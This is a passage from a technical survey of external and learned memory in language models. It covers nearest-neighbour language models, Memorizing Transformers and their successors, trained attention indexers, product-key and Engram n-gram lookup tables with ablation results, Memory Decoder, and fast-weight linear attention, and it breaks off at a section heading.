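Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built kNN-LM, which adds a datastore to an already trained language model. They ran the model once over a collection of text and saved one entry per token. Each entry's key is a vector f(c) that the model computes from the preceding text c, and its value is the token that came next. For their main test, on a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103, the datastore had 103 million entries.

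To predict the next token after a new text x, the system computes f(x) and finds the 1,024 stored keys nearest to it. Each neighbour i gets a weight that shrinks with its distance dᵢ from f(x), and neighbours with the same next token pool their weights:

p_kNN(y) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours with value y / Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours

The system then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

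p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

The number λ is the same for every token, and 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103.

One test passage describes a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The nearest neighbour was a training sentence about the lasting impact of the same team's captain, and the lookup gave "development" a probability of 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives about 0.34. A failed lookup does limited harm because the mixture keeps three quarters of the model's own probability for the right word even when all the neighbours are wrong.

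The datastore lowered perplexity on the test articles from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it contained only text the model had already trained on. To test whether memorising the text in the weights would help as much, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second transformer until it predicted every training token perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the original. This lowered perplexity on validation text by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. They argue that a transformer is good at giving similar contexts similar vectors, and that forcing it to memorise the training text in its weights damages this ability.

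*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval, by combining predictions from two of the model's internal vectors.

Testing the memory with text the model wasn't trained on therefore gives better evidence for the memory itself. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and it reached a perplexity of 19.59. Adding a datastore built from about 3 billion tokens lowered this to 13.73, below the 15.17 of a model of the same size trained on all 3 billion. A datastore of books also lowered a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, though a model trained on books reached 11.89.

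kNN-LM uses its lookup only to adjust the final prediction. A retrieved neighbour can make a word more likely, but the network cannot process the neighbour itself. The experiments measured prediction rather than reasoning.

### Reading in segments of 512 tokens

Wu and colleagues moved the lookup inside the network, so that the layers above it can work on what it returns. An attention layer usually runs several attention calculations side by side, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The main model had 12 layers with eight heads each and about 200 million weights. Only its ninth layer used the external memory, where every head had a separate store. During training the procedure is as follows:

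1. Split a long document into segments of 512 tokens and feed them to the model in order, one segment per training step.
2. In every layer, let each token attend to the nearby text in the usual way.
3. In the ninth layer, also compare each token's query with the keys in memory and fetch the 32 best matches with their values.
4. Apply a softmax to the scores of those 32 entries and return the weighted sum of their values.
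5. Combine this result with the result of attending to the nearby text.
6. Add the segment's keys and values from the ninth layer to the memory, and drop the oldest entries if it is full.
7. Clear the memory when the document ends.

The combination in step 5 uses a gate. If m is the result from memory and c the result from the nearby text, the head outputs

g m + (1 − g) c, with g = σ(b)

The gate g lies between 0 and 1. Each head learns a single value of b, so it uses the same mixture for every token. During training, most heads came to rely almost entirely on the memory, while the other eleven layers still attended only to nearby text.

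Restricting the softmax to 32 entries prevents the dilution that affects ordinary attention over a very large memory. If one entry scores 10 and the rest score 0, that entry gets 2% of the weight among a million entries but more than 99% among 32. This works only if the search ranks the right entry among the first 32. Wu and colleagues used an approximate search that finds about 90% of the true best matches. Cruder approximations did not noticeably harm the model.

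As with the key-value cache, the model does not select what to store, and entries stay unchanged until they are removed. The search does not depend on how far back an entry is.

### Training without a gradient into the memory

Gradients in a Neural Turing Machine travel from a read back to the earlier write that stored the data, but in a Memorizing Transformer they stop at the retrieved entries. Wu and colleagues did this to save computation. The stored keys and values depend on the model's weights, so passing gradients through them would mean recomputing the whole memory with the current weights at every training step. Stopping the gradients lets the program reuse the vectors it computed earlier.

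The model can still learn to store useful vectors because it also uses each key and value when attending to nearby text, which trains the matrices that produce them. It therefore doesn't need a separate loss to arrange its keys, unlike Kaiser and colleagues' memory. Training can also adjust the queries and the gate according to how well a lookup worked.

The drawback of this saving is that stored vectors go out of date, because the weights change after every training step and the vectors do not. With 512 tokens per step, the oldest entry in a memory of 65,000 is about 128 steps out of date, and in a memory of 262,000 about 512 steps. Wu and colleagues call such entries stale. They rescaled all keys and queries to a standard length so that old and new keys would at least not differ in size. Training from scratch with a large memory was still sometimes unstable, so for the largest memories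 they trained with a smaller one first and enlarged it for the last 20,000 steps. Staleness affects only training, since the weights of a finished model stay fixed.

Wu and colleagues concluded from one comparison that a differentiable memory was "not as important as one might suspect". A model with a window of 512 tokens and a memory of 1,536 entries can reach about as far back as one with a window of 2,048 tokens. The larger window works in all twelve layers and passes gradients everywhere, while the memory works in only one layer and passes none. Yet the two models had similar perplexities, at 14.97 with the memory and 14.81 with the larger window on web pages, and 2.61 and 2.69 respectively on mathematics papers.

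A Memorizing Transformer does not pass gradients into its memory, unlike the designs of 2014 and 2016, which kept every memory operation differentiable. Even the sparse access memory of Rae and colleagues passed gradients through its earlier states. But those networks had to learn what to write and where. A Memorizing Transformer writes everything by rule, so it has much less to learn from such gradients. The result does not show that a network that chooses its own writes could learn without them.

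### How much the memory helped

Wu and colleagues tested the design on five kinds of long text. For web pages, they used documents of at least 4,096 tokens from C4, a large collection of scraped pages. Some of the models also had a short-range cache, which keeps the keys and values of the preceding text in every layer. The table gives the perplexities.

| Window | Short-range cache | External memory | Maths papers | Books | Web pages | Code | Formal proofs |
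|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | None | 3.29 | 13.71 | 17.20 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| 512 | None | 8,192 | 2.49 | 12.29 | 14.42 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| 512 | 512 | None | 2.67 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| 512 | 512 | 8,192 | 2.37 | 11.93 | 14.04 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 512 | 512 | 65,000 | 2.31 | 11.62 | 14.04 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | None | 2.42 | 11.88 | 14.03 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 65,000 | 2.26 | 11.37 | 13.64 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

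External memory helps most when the model has a short context. Adding a memory of 8,192 entries to a model with a context of only 512 tokens lowered its perplexity on web pages from 17.20 to 14.42. A model with a window of 2,048 tokens and a cache of the same size reached 14.03 without external memory. Adding a memory of 65,000 entries to that stronger model lowered perplexity by about 3% on web pages, 4% on books and 14% on code. Code benefits more because programs often use functions defined many thousands of tokens earlier.

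More memory generally helped when the documents were long enough to fill it. On mathematics papers, enlarging the memory from 8,192 entries to 262,000 lowered perplexity from 2.37 to 2.26. Almost no paper in the collection would have filled a larger memory.

Wu and colleagues also built models with up to 8 billion weights, and the memory helped at every size. On mathematics papers, a model with 8,192 memory entries matched the perplexity of an ordinary transformer with five times as many weights. This comparison only covers predicting text in long technical documents, where looking up earlier notation is especially useful.

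Memory can also be added to a model that was first trained without it. Wu and colleagues took a transformer with 1 billion weights and continued its training with a memory of 65,000 entries. After 20,000 steps, or 4% of the original training, it had closed 85% of the performance gap with a model of the same size that had used memory from the start. After 100,000 steps, it had closed the entire gap.

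Larger memories made training slower. For the model with 200 million weights, a training step took 0.2 seconds without memory, 0.25 seconds with 8,192 entries and 0.6 seconds with 65,000.

The details of the lookup mattered less. Fetching 128 entries instead of 32 lowered the perplexity on mathematics papers from 2.38 to 2.37, and adding a second memory layer brought no further gain. The position of the memory layer had a somewhat larger effect. Perplexity was 2.36 or 2.37 with the memory in layer 6 or 9, but 2.40 in layer 3 and 2.43 in layer 12.

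### What the model fetched

Wu and colleagues tested one model with a memory of 8,192 entries and then with 32,000, and compared its predictions for each token of a randomly chosen mathematics paper to find out what the model used its memory for. The larger memory helped on average, but most of the improvement came from a small share of the tokens. Some predictions became worse, possibly because the extra entries had pushed a useful one out of the best matches.

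The memory most improved the prediction of rare words, such as proper names, citations and function names, whose earlier uses lay outside the window. When the model predicted a citation, it retrieved earlier mentions of the same work. In code, it retrieved earlier uses of the same function.

The clearest cases came from formal proofs written for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. These proofs often cite a lemma, a smaller result proved earlier, by name. When the model had to complete the name "markov_inequality", it fetched an entry from the body of that lemma, about 21,600 tokens earlier. Wu and colleagues checked ten predictions of lemma names by hand. In eight, the model had fetched the body of the lemma it needed, and in the other two it had fetched only nearby material.

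Matching the name alone would not explain this, because the body of a lemma states what it proves and need not repeat its name. The keys must therefore contain some information about the surrounding text. However, ten cases are a small sample, and an entry the model fetched may not have determined its prediction.

### Stale entries and distraction

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*, avoided stale entries by using two networks. A trained language model with 24 layers reads the text and supplies the keys and values from its eighteenth layer. A second network with 12 layers learns to search the store and use what it finds. The first network's weights are frozen, so entries stay valid throughout training.

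Their system, LongMem, also searches for groups of four neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. It averages the keys in each group, which makes the index a quarter of the size, and fetches the 16 groups that match best.

Wang and colleagues compared LongMem with their own reconstruction of a Memorizing Transformer. In one test, a model reads up to 8,000 tokens of a story and must pick the true beginning of the next chapter from several false ones. LongMem was right 40.5% of the time, the Memorizing Transformer 28.7%, and the original language model 18.4%. But LongMem had 558 million weights and the other two had 407 million, so fresh memory entries may account for only part of its lead.

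LongMem could also store labelled examples. With 2,000 in memory and 20 in the window, it averaged 66.7% accuracy on five text classification tasks. The Memorizing Transformer scored 58.6% with the same examples, no better than the original model without a memory.

On books that averaged between 8,000 and 50,000 tokens, LongMem had lower perplexity with a memory of 16,000 entries than with one of 65,000. Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Transformer*, studied a likely reason, which they call the distraction issue. They let a layer of an ordinary transformer attend to earlier text from the current document together with text from unrelated documents. When the layer could attend to d documents, the current one received only about 1/d of the attention, as if the model could not tell them apart. Ordinary training does not require a model to make this distinction, because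 unrelated documents do not normally share a context window.

The remedy changes the training and leaves the lookup almost unchanged. At each step, the memory layer attends to the previous segment of the current document and to segments from as many as 127 others. The model still learns only by predicting the next token, and to do this well it has to give keys from unrelated texts different directions. Gradients pass through all of these keys and values, which the program recomputes each time, so none is stale. The model uses the large searchable memory only after training.

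This training let small models search far more text than they had trained on. One model with 37 million weights trained on 512-token documents, each containing a list of arbitrary pairs. Given one item of a pair, it could then find the other over 92% of the time in a memory of 16 million tokens. LongLLaMA, a larger model trained on 8,000 tokens at a time, found a passkey hidden in a long text in 94.5% of cases at 100,000 tokens and 73% at 256,000. Both tasks involve an exact match with a single item, which is about the easiest kind of lookup.

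Tworkowski and colleagues also retested whether gradients help. They gave both designs only the previous segment as memory, with no unrelated documents. On books, with 512-token segments, the version with gradients had a perplexity of 14.18 and the Memorizing Transformer 14.68. With 2,048-token segments, the figures were 14.11 and 14.43. Some of this difference may come from fresh entries. The earlier conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form, that a memory works without gradients but somewhat better with them.

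Tworkowski and colleagues found that the gate in the 2022 design made no difference, so they put the retrieved entries and the nearby text into a single softmax. In LongLLaMA they also dropped the nearest-neighbour search and let the memory layers attend to every entry, because the results were nearly the same and the code was simpler.

### One index for every layer

A Memorizing Transformer searches in only one layer because each head of each layer has its own keys and values. Searching in six layers of twelve heads would take 144 stores, one for the keys and one for the values of each head. *Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single store for models with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input text into vectors, and every layer of the decoder attends to those same vectors while the decoder writes the output.

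The method depends on the order of multiplication. Let h be the encoder's vector for an input token and z the decoder's current vector, both written as rows. A head computes its query as zW and its key as hU, where W and U are its learned matrices. The score is then

(zW)(hU)ᵀ = (zWUᵀ)hᵀ

The form on the left needs separate stored keys for each head, while the form on the right applies the matrices only on the decoder's side, so the store can hold h itself, which is the same for all heads and layers. The values also come from h, so the program can calculate them after the search. With 1,024 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, a million tokens take up 2 gigabytes. The saving would be smaller in a decoder-only model, where each layer computes a new vector for every token and would need its own store.

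The rearrangement does not change the attention formula, so Bertsch and colleagues could add the search to an already trained model without further training. In early tests, the entries that each head fetched had received over 99% of its attention when it attended to everything. They then used the method to summarize whole books, which averaged 143,000 tokens, with BART, a model with a window of 1,024 tokens. Without retraining, the share of names in the reference summary that also appeared in BART's summary rose from 10.0% to 21.9%. A trained version with the lookup in a single layer, as in a Memorizing Transformer, reached only 10.1%.

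ROUGE-1, a common score that counts words shared with the reference summary, fell slightly, from 36.4 to 35.5. The unmodified BART scored 36.4 after reading only the first 1,024 tokens of each book, which suggests that ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of how much of the book a model used.

Searching in every layer clearly helped here, whereas Wu and colleagues gained nothing from a second memory layer. The difference in tasks could explain this. Predicting the next token depends mostly on nearby text, which the other layers of a Memorizing Transformer can attend to. A summary draws on the entire book, but a decoder layer without the search can attend only to the book's opening pages.

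### Learned search in current models

By 2025, developers had built a similar search into large commercial models, in which it covers the context window itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that attends only to selected entries of its key-value cache. For every token it stores an extra key k, used only for searching. A small network called the lightning indexer computes several search queries qⱼ for the current token and scores each earlier token s:

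I(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, qⱼ · k(s))

The weights wⱼ also depend on the current token. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention to them. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the cache.

The Memorizing Transformer used the same keys for searching and for attention, in the hope that training them for attention would also make them suitable for search. The lightning indexer has its own keys and is trained directly on what to find. *IndexCache* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model attends to everything, and only the indexer is trained, learning to reproduce the model's attention pattern. In the second, the model attends only to what the indexer selects, and the whole model is trained while the indexer continues to learn from the attention pattern. DeepSeek added the mechanism to an existing model this way, much as Wu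 and colleagues had done with theirs.

According to *LiteTopK* (2026), DeepSeek's later V4 models use the same mechanism, and context windows of a million tokens are increasingly common. Z.ai's GLM-5 models also use the mechanism.

The selection reduces the computation needed for attention, but the indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Its total work therefore grows with the square of the text's length, although each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) finds that in long texts, the search has replaced attention as the step that takes up most of the time needed to generate a token. Both *Multi-layer Indexer* and *IndexCache* reduce the indexer's work by letting several layers share one selection.

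These models blur the distinction between a context window and an external memory. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes kNN-LM as explicit memory, because it has a separate store with its own lookup, and the key-value cache as implicit memory, a by-product of the model's computation. A cache with a trained index has features of both, because attention produces its contents but a separate mechanism selects which of them the model reads.

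The index does not shrink the cache. The model must keep every key and value in case it has to look them up for a later token, and the index adds another key for each token. The machine used for *Multi-layer Indexer* had room for the keys and values of six texts of 128,000 tokens at a time, or two of 195,000.

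## Can a model keep its knowledge in a large lookup table?

A Memorizing Transformer looks up text it has recently read. A memory layer instead holds general knowledge, such as who wrote a novel, in a large table of keys and values. Gradient descent fills the table during training, and afterwards the model only reads from it. A plain transformer uses nearly all its weights on every token, so adding weights to store more facts increases the computation per token. But a table can hold billions of numbers while the model reads only a few rows per token.

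The model still has to find the right rows. Comparing a query with every key in a million-row table for every token would cancel most of the saving.

### A million keys from two thousand halves

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, made the search cheap by building each key from two halves. The layer stores n first halves and n second halves, and every combination of the two is the key of one entry, so 2n stored vectors give n² entries. The layer also cuts the query q into halves q₁ and q₂. The score of the entry that combines first half aᵢ with second half bⱼ is

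s(i, j) = q₁ · aᵢ + q₂ · bⱼ

With n = 1,000, the table has a million entries. The layer compares q₁ with the 1,000 first halves and q₂ with the 1,000 second halves, which takes as much arithmetic as 1,000 full-length comparisons. To find the best 32 entries, it keeps the 32 highest-scoring halves on each side, adds up the scores of their 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and takes the 32 highest.

For a smaller case, suppose the layer retrieves the best two entries. The top first halves are number 17 with a score of 5 and number 402 with 4, and the top second halves are number 88 with 3 and number 9 with 1. The four combinations have summed scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the layer reads entries (17, 88) and (402, 88).

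Apart from ties, this shortcut never misses any of the best 32 entries. If an entry's first half were outside the best 32, then 32 other first halves would score higher. Combining each of them with the same second half would give 32 better entries, so the original entry could not be among the best 32.

The layer then returns a softmax-weighted sum of the 32 values. Each entry has its own value, so a million entries with values of 1,024 numbers each add about a billion parameters. Lample and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer with such a memory predicted text better than a 24-layer transformer without one and ran about twice as fast.

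Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, enlarged the table to 128 billion parameters and used it with base models of up to 8 billion. Their models outperformed ordinary transformers that used more than twice the computation, with the largest gains on factual questions. They also outperformed mixture-of-experts models with the same computation and number of parameters.

That last comparison matters most, because mixture-of-experts models already separate the number of parameters from the amount of computation per token. In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately after attention. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The unused experts add parameters but no computation, like the unread rows of a table. A table therefore has to improve the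 model more than the extra experts that could replace it.

### Addresses computed from the text itself

A product-key search can't start until the model has computed a query. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) removed the search in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram, their module from DeepSeek and Peking University, calculates row numbers directly from the last few tokens of the text, called an n-gram.

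They argue that transformers waste early layers on recognising familiar phrases. In an example from earlier research, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, its first layers represent only a country, its fourth layer represents a royal title, and its sixth represents the person. A table could supply a vector for the phrase straight away.

In their main model, Engram works as follows at each token:

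1. Replace tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", with a single standard token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
3. Put each of these n-grams through eight hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn any input into a row number. Each function has its own table.
4. Read the 16 rows and join them into one memory vector e.
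5. Multiply e by learned matrices to get a key k and a value v, and scale v by a gate that depends on the context.
6. Blend the result with those of a few earlier positions, and add it to the token's hidden vector h.

Hashing is necessary because 128,000 tokens can form about 16 billion pairs, far too many to give each its own row. Different n-grams therefore share rows, which researchers call a collision. If 10 million different pairs occur in practice and each table has a million rows, each row serves about ten pairs. But two pairs that share a row in one table have only a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a row in any other given table, so the two pairs almost never share all eight rows.

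The gate deals with rows that are irrelevant, either because of a collision or because a phrase has several meanings:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Without the learned scaling factors, the expression inside σ equals √d times the cosine similarity of h and k. With d = 2,560, as in the main model, the gate's value is 0.93 at a similarity of only 0.05 and 0.07 at −0.05. The hidden vector h has already been through at least one attention layer, so the gate can use context that the n-gram lacks.

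In Cheng and colleagues' plots, the gates opened most clearly at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the lookup can't match by meaning. "France's capital" and "the capital of France" end in different n-grams and lead to different rows, so the rest of the network has to connect them.

### Dividing parameters between experts and table

To find out how large the table should be, Cheng and colleagues held both the total number of parameters and the number used per token constant. The parameters not used for a given token can be in either experts or table rows. The team trained models with different splits between the two at two sizes, 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion total parameters.

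At both sizes, the best models had about 20% to 25% of the spare parameters in the table. At the larger size, the loss on validation text fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4%. Results got worse as the table's share grew beyond that range, and at about 60% the model did about as well as with no table. Experts appear to be a wasteful way to store fixed phrases, but a table can't do the computation that they do.

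Cheng and colleagues also tested enlarging the table without reducing the number of experts. They attached tables of about 258,000 to 10 million rows to a model with 3 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily over the whole range, while the computation per token stayed the same.

### The comparison at 27 billion parameters

The main test compared four models trained on the same 262 billion tokens, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token. Engram-27B has 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, and uses the freed parameters for a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters. Engram-40B has the same experts and a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

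| Test | No experts, 4B | Experts only, 27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (little-known people and works) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

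The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the MMLU scores in the paper's results differ by 3.0. The 3.4-point gain is on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

Engram-27B beat the experts-only model on every test in this main comparison. It gained 5 points on reasoning puzzles but only 0.2 on PopQA, which tests recall of the kind of obscure fact that a table might be expected to store. Yet the table does contain facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off in a trained model, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but between 81% and 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The most likely explanation is that the table mostly stored facts that experts would otherwise have stored, freeing the rest of the network for other work.

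Two measurements of the network's layers fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues converted the hidden vectors of each layer into predictions, and found that the early layers of the Engram models were closer to the final answer than those of the model with experts only. They also compared the two networks' vectors for names, and found that layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled layer 12 of the other model. They conclude that the table works like extra depth. The similarity of the vectors is consistent with that, but doesn't prove that the saved layers caused the gains in reasoning.

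The table also helped with long texts. Cheng and colleagues compared the model with experts only to an earlier copy of Engram-27B that had the same training loss, so a generally better model can't explain the difference in their results. After both had the same extra training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the model with experts only scored 84.2 on finding several items hidden in a long passage, and the Engram copy scored 97.0. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to attention having more capacity for distant text when the table handles local phrases. On finding a single hidden item, however, the Engram copy scored 97.6 and the model with experts only scored 100.

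### Keeping the table outside the graphics processor

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can work them out before the model reaches the memory layer. It can keep the table in host memory (its ordinary RAM), which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics processor (GPU). While the GPU computes the first layer, the computer fetches the rows that the second layer will need. A mixture-of-experts model can't fetch its experts early in this way, because its router uses hidden vectors to choose them and those vectors haven't been computed yet.

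Cheng and colleagues found that a table of 100 billion parameters in host memory slowed a model of 4 billion parameters by 1.9% and one of 8 billion by 2.8%. They tested only speed with this table. The largest table whose effect on answers they measured had 18.5 billion parameters.

### Did other researchers get the same gains?

No independent group appears to have repeated the 27-billion-parameter comparison with equal budgets. Published follow-ups cover parts of the design, with mixed results.

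The clearest failure is in *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two language models called Metis-1.6. Both had Engram-style tables, and training nearly closed the gates in both. After the final stage of training, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, and removing the table made almost no difference. The report offers two explanations. The layers before the table already combined each token with its neighbours, which left the table little to add. Each table also had only about 1.7 million rows for a training text of 805 billion tokens, so common and rare n-grams shared rows.

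A controlled experiment in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) casts some doubt on the second explanation. Lin gave each of the 100,000 most common two-token sequences, and as many three-token ones, its own row, while rarer n-grams still shared rows. Lin compared this with a version that used ordinary hashing and had exactly the same number of parameters. Over three training runs each, the average loss was 4.4799 with the separate rows and 4.4809 with ordinary hashing, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Lin suggests that sharing rows may even help by reducing overfitting. But these models trained on only 82 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Metis-1.6 used, and far fewer n-grams have to share rows in so short a text.

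Lin also found that the gate was larger for common n-grams, even late in training, when predictions at those positions had become worse than at rare ones. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in a large finished model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where gates were smaller for common n-grams in every layer and every kind of text measured. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", for example, one gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of the novel's name. The pattern Lin saw may therefore be specific to small models or to an early stage of training.

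*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that the table's contents hardly mattered in models that generate images piece by piece. Most of the benefit came from the additional gated pathway through the network. This is weak evidence about language, since image fragments have no obvious equivalent of names and set phrases, but it shows that adding a table can improve a model for reasons other than what the table stores.

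Other researchers have changed how the rows are addressed or filled. *Lngram* (2026) computes row numbers from the model's hidden vectors instead of its tokens, which avoids collisions but means that rows can't be fetched before the model starts computing. In *TF-Engram*, Ma and Jiang (2026) filled a table without training the language model. They collected phrases from large bodies of text, turned each one into a vector with a separate network, and stored the vectors on a solid-state drive. With this table, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 57.6 to 59.4 over ten tests.

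### Tables in released models

At least three released language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and LongCat-Flash-Lite, now have large n-gram tables. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists Engram among the model's components. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the table has 196 billion parameters and the rest of the network has 552 billion. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports that Google uses a similar technique in its Gemma models, so far mostly small ones.

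In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested all three models with their tables and then with every lookup returning zero. The average covers 40 tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Table size | Average, with and without table | PopQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 203 GB | 79.8 → 73.5 | 44.2 → 20.9 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 102 GB | 75.6 → 72.4 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
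| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 63 GB | 68.2 → 30.5 | 26.6 → 11.8 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

Without its lookup table, DeepSeek's model loses more than half of its obscure facts but almost none of its arithmetic. Chen and colleagues, using a different test setup, measured an even larger loss on PopQA, where the score fell by 36.8 points from 52.4. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. LongCat-Flash-Lite needs its table for everything, including arithmetic.

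These figures measure how much a finished model depends on its table, not how much the table improved it, because a model trained without one would have stored the same facts elsewhere. Measuring the improvement requires a comparison at equal size, like the one with 27 billion parameters, where the gain on PopQA was 0.2 points.

A large table also needs a lot of memory. For each token, DeepSeek's model reads 24 rows of 256 numbers in each of two layers, or about 12 kilobytes at one byte per number, but all 203 gigabytes have to be available in case they are needed. Chen and colleagues found that splitting a table across eight GPUs left one-ninth as much space for the key-value cache as keeping the table in host memory.

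Han and colleagues compressed DeepSeek's table to 51 gigabytes by storing each number in about two bits, and the average score was essentially unchanged at 79.9. When Chen and colleagues used about one bit per number, the PopQA score fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 for the most popular quarter. The original model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, but the compressed model named the wrong author.

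Gates calculated from the one-bit table are nearly identical to those from the full table, so the system can read the one-bit version of every row first, then fetch more bits only for the rows with the most influence. At an average of 2.1 bits per lookup, this method lowered the PopQA score by about 0.2 points.

### A second network in place of a table

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, store knowledge in a second transformer that runs beside the language model. They train it to imitate the nearest-neighbour lookup of kNN-LM, so that the finished system no longer needs the datastore. Their datastore had 207 billion entries, one for each token of the training text. For each context, the second network learns to match the probabilities that the lookup would return, as well as to predict the actual next token:

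loss = β × (mismatch with the lookup) + (1 − β) × (error on the next token)

During inference, both networks read the same text and the system blends their predictions, just as kNN-LM blends its network's predictions with the lookup's. On a biology dataset, the second network's most likely token matched the lookup's 87% of the time.

Wei and colleagues emphasise that a model with 410 million parameters, joined to a memory with 6.9 billion, averaged 37.34 over 17 tests, while an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 37.24. But the memory began as a copy of the family's fully trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, which scores 36.30 by itself, and was then trained on another 300 billion tokens. Most of the performance was therefore already present in the original model, and the extra training and the small model together added about one point.

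In a smaller experiment, Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of imitating a lookup by training two networks of the same size on the same biology data with the same amount of computation. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other, the memory, to imitate a lookup. A model that scored 5.4 by itself scored 13.0 with the ordinary network attached and 23.2 with the memory. On Chinese law, the scores were 29.1 and 30.8, so the memory's advantage varies greatly between subjects.

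### Are these tables external memory?

Learned tables are external memory in the broad sense. Graves and colleagues applied a stricter test to the differentiable neural computer (DNC) in 2016, asking whether the network behaves the same regardless of the memory's size.

The tables that models learn in training fail this test. If an engineer adds one more first half to a product-key memory with n = 1,000, the table gains 1,000 entries whose values are meaningless until further training sets them. Resizing a hashed table does more damage, because the row number is typically the remainder when a large number calculated from the n-gram is divided by the number of rows. For 10,000,000, the remainder is 810 in a table of 1,009 rows and 677 in one of 1,013. Adding four rows would therefore send nearly every n-gram to a row that training had filled for others. Memory Decoder has no rows, but an engineer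 can replace the whole network, for example by exchanging a biology memory for a law memory.

Tables with a separate entry for each phrase come closer. Ma and Jiang can add phrases to their table without retraining the language model. *EngramEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts in a model, leaves the trained table unchanged and keeps its edits in a second store, with one entry for each exact sequence of tokens. A new entry can affect only text that contains its sequence. But in all these designs, the contents stay fixed while the model runs, so nothing a user writes in a conversation is added to the table.

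## Can a model rewrite its memory while it runs?

A run-time memory changes while the model is in use, so the model can replace what it stored earlier, as a Neural Turing Machine does. Most current designs keep this memory at a fixed size, so a long text needs no more storage than a short one. The simplest designs store the whole memory in a single matrix.

### Fast weights

In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber built systems in which one network changes the weights of another. Ordinary training sets the first network's weights. The second network's weights are called fast weights because they change at every step of the input, even after training.

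One version stores pairs of vectors in a matrix S. To store the value v under the key k, it adds their outer product, which is the table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k:

S ← S + v kᵀ

To read with a query q, it multiplies S by q. If S holds several pairs, the result is

S q = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

Each value therefore counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles), the query kᵢ returns exactly vᵢ. Kohonen's associative memory used the same sum with ready-made patterns, but here the first network learns which keys and values to produce.

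*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that a transformer's attention layer computes this same sum if its softmax is removed. The model can then add each token's outer product to S and discard the key and value. Researchers call this linear attention because the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, S has 4,096 numbers however long the text is, while a key-value cache reaches that size after 32 tokens.

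### Correcting instead of adding

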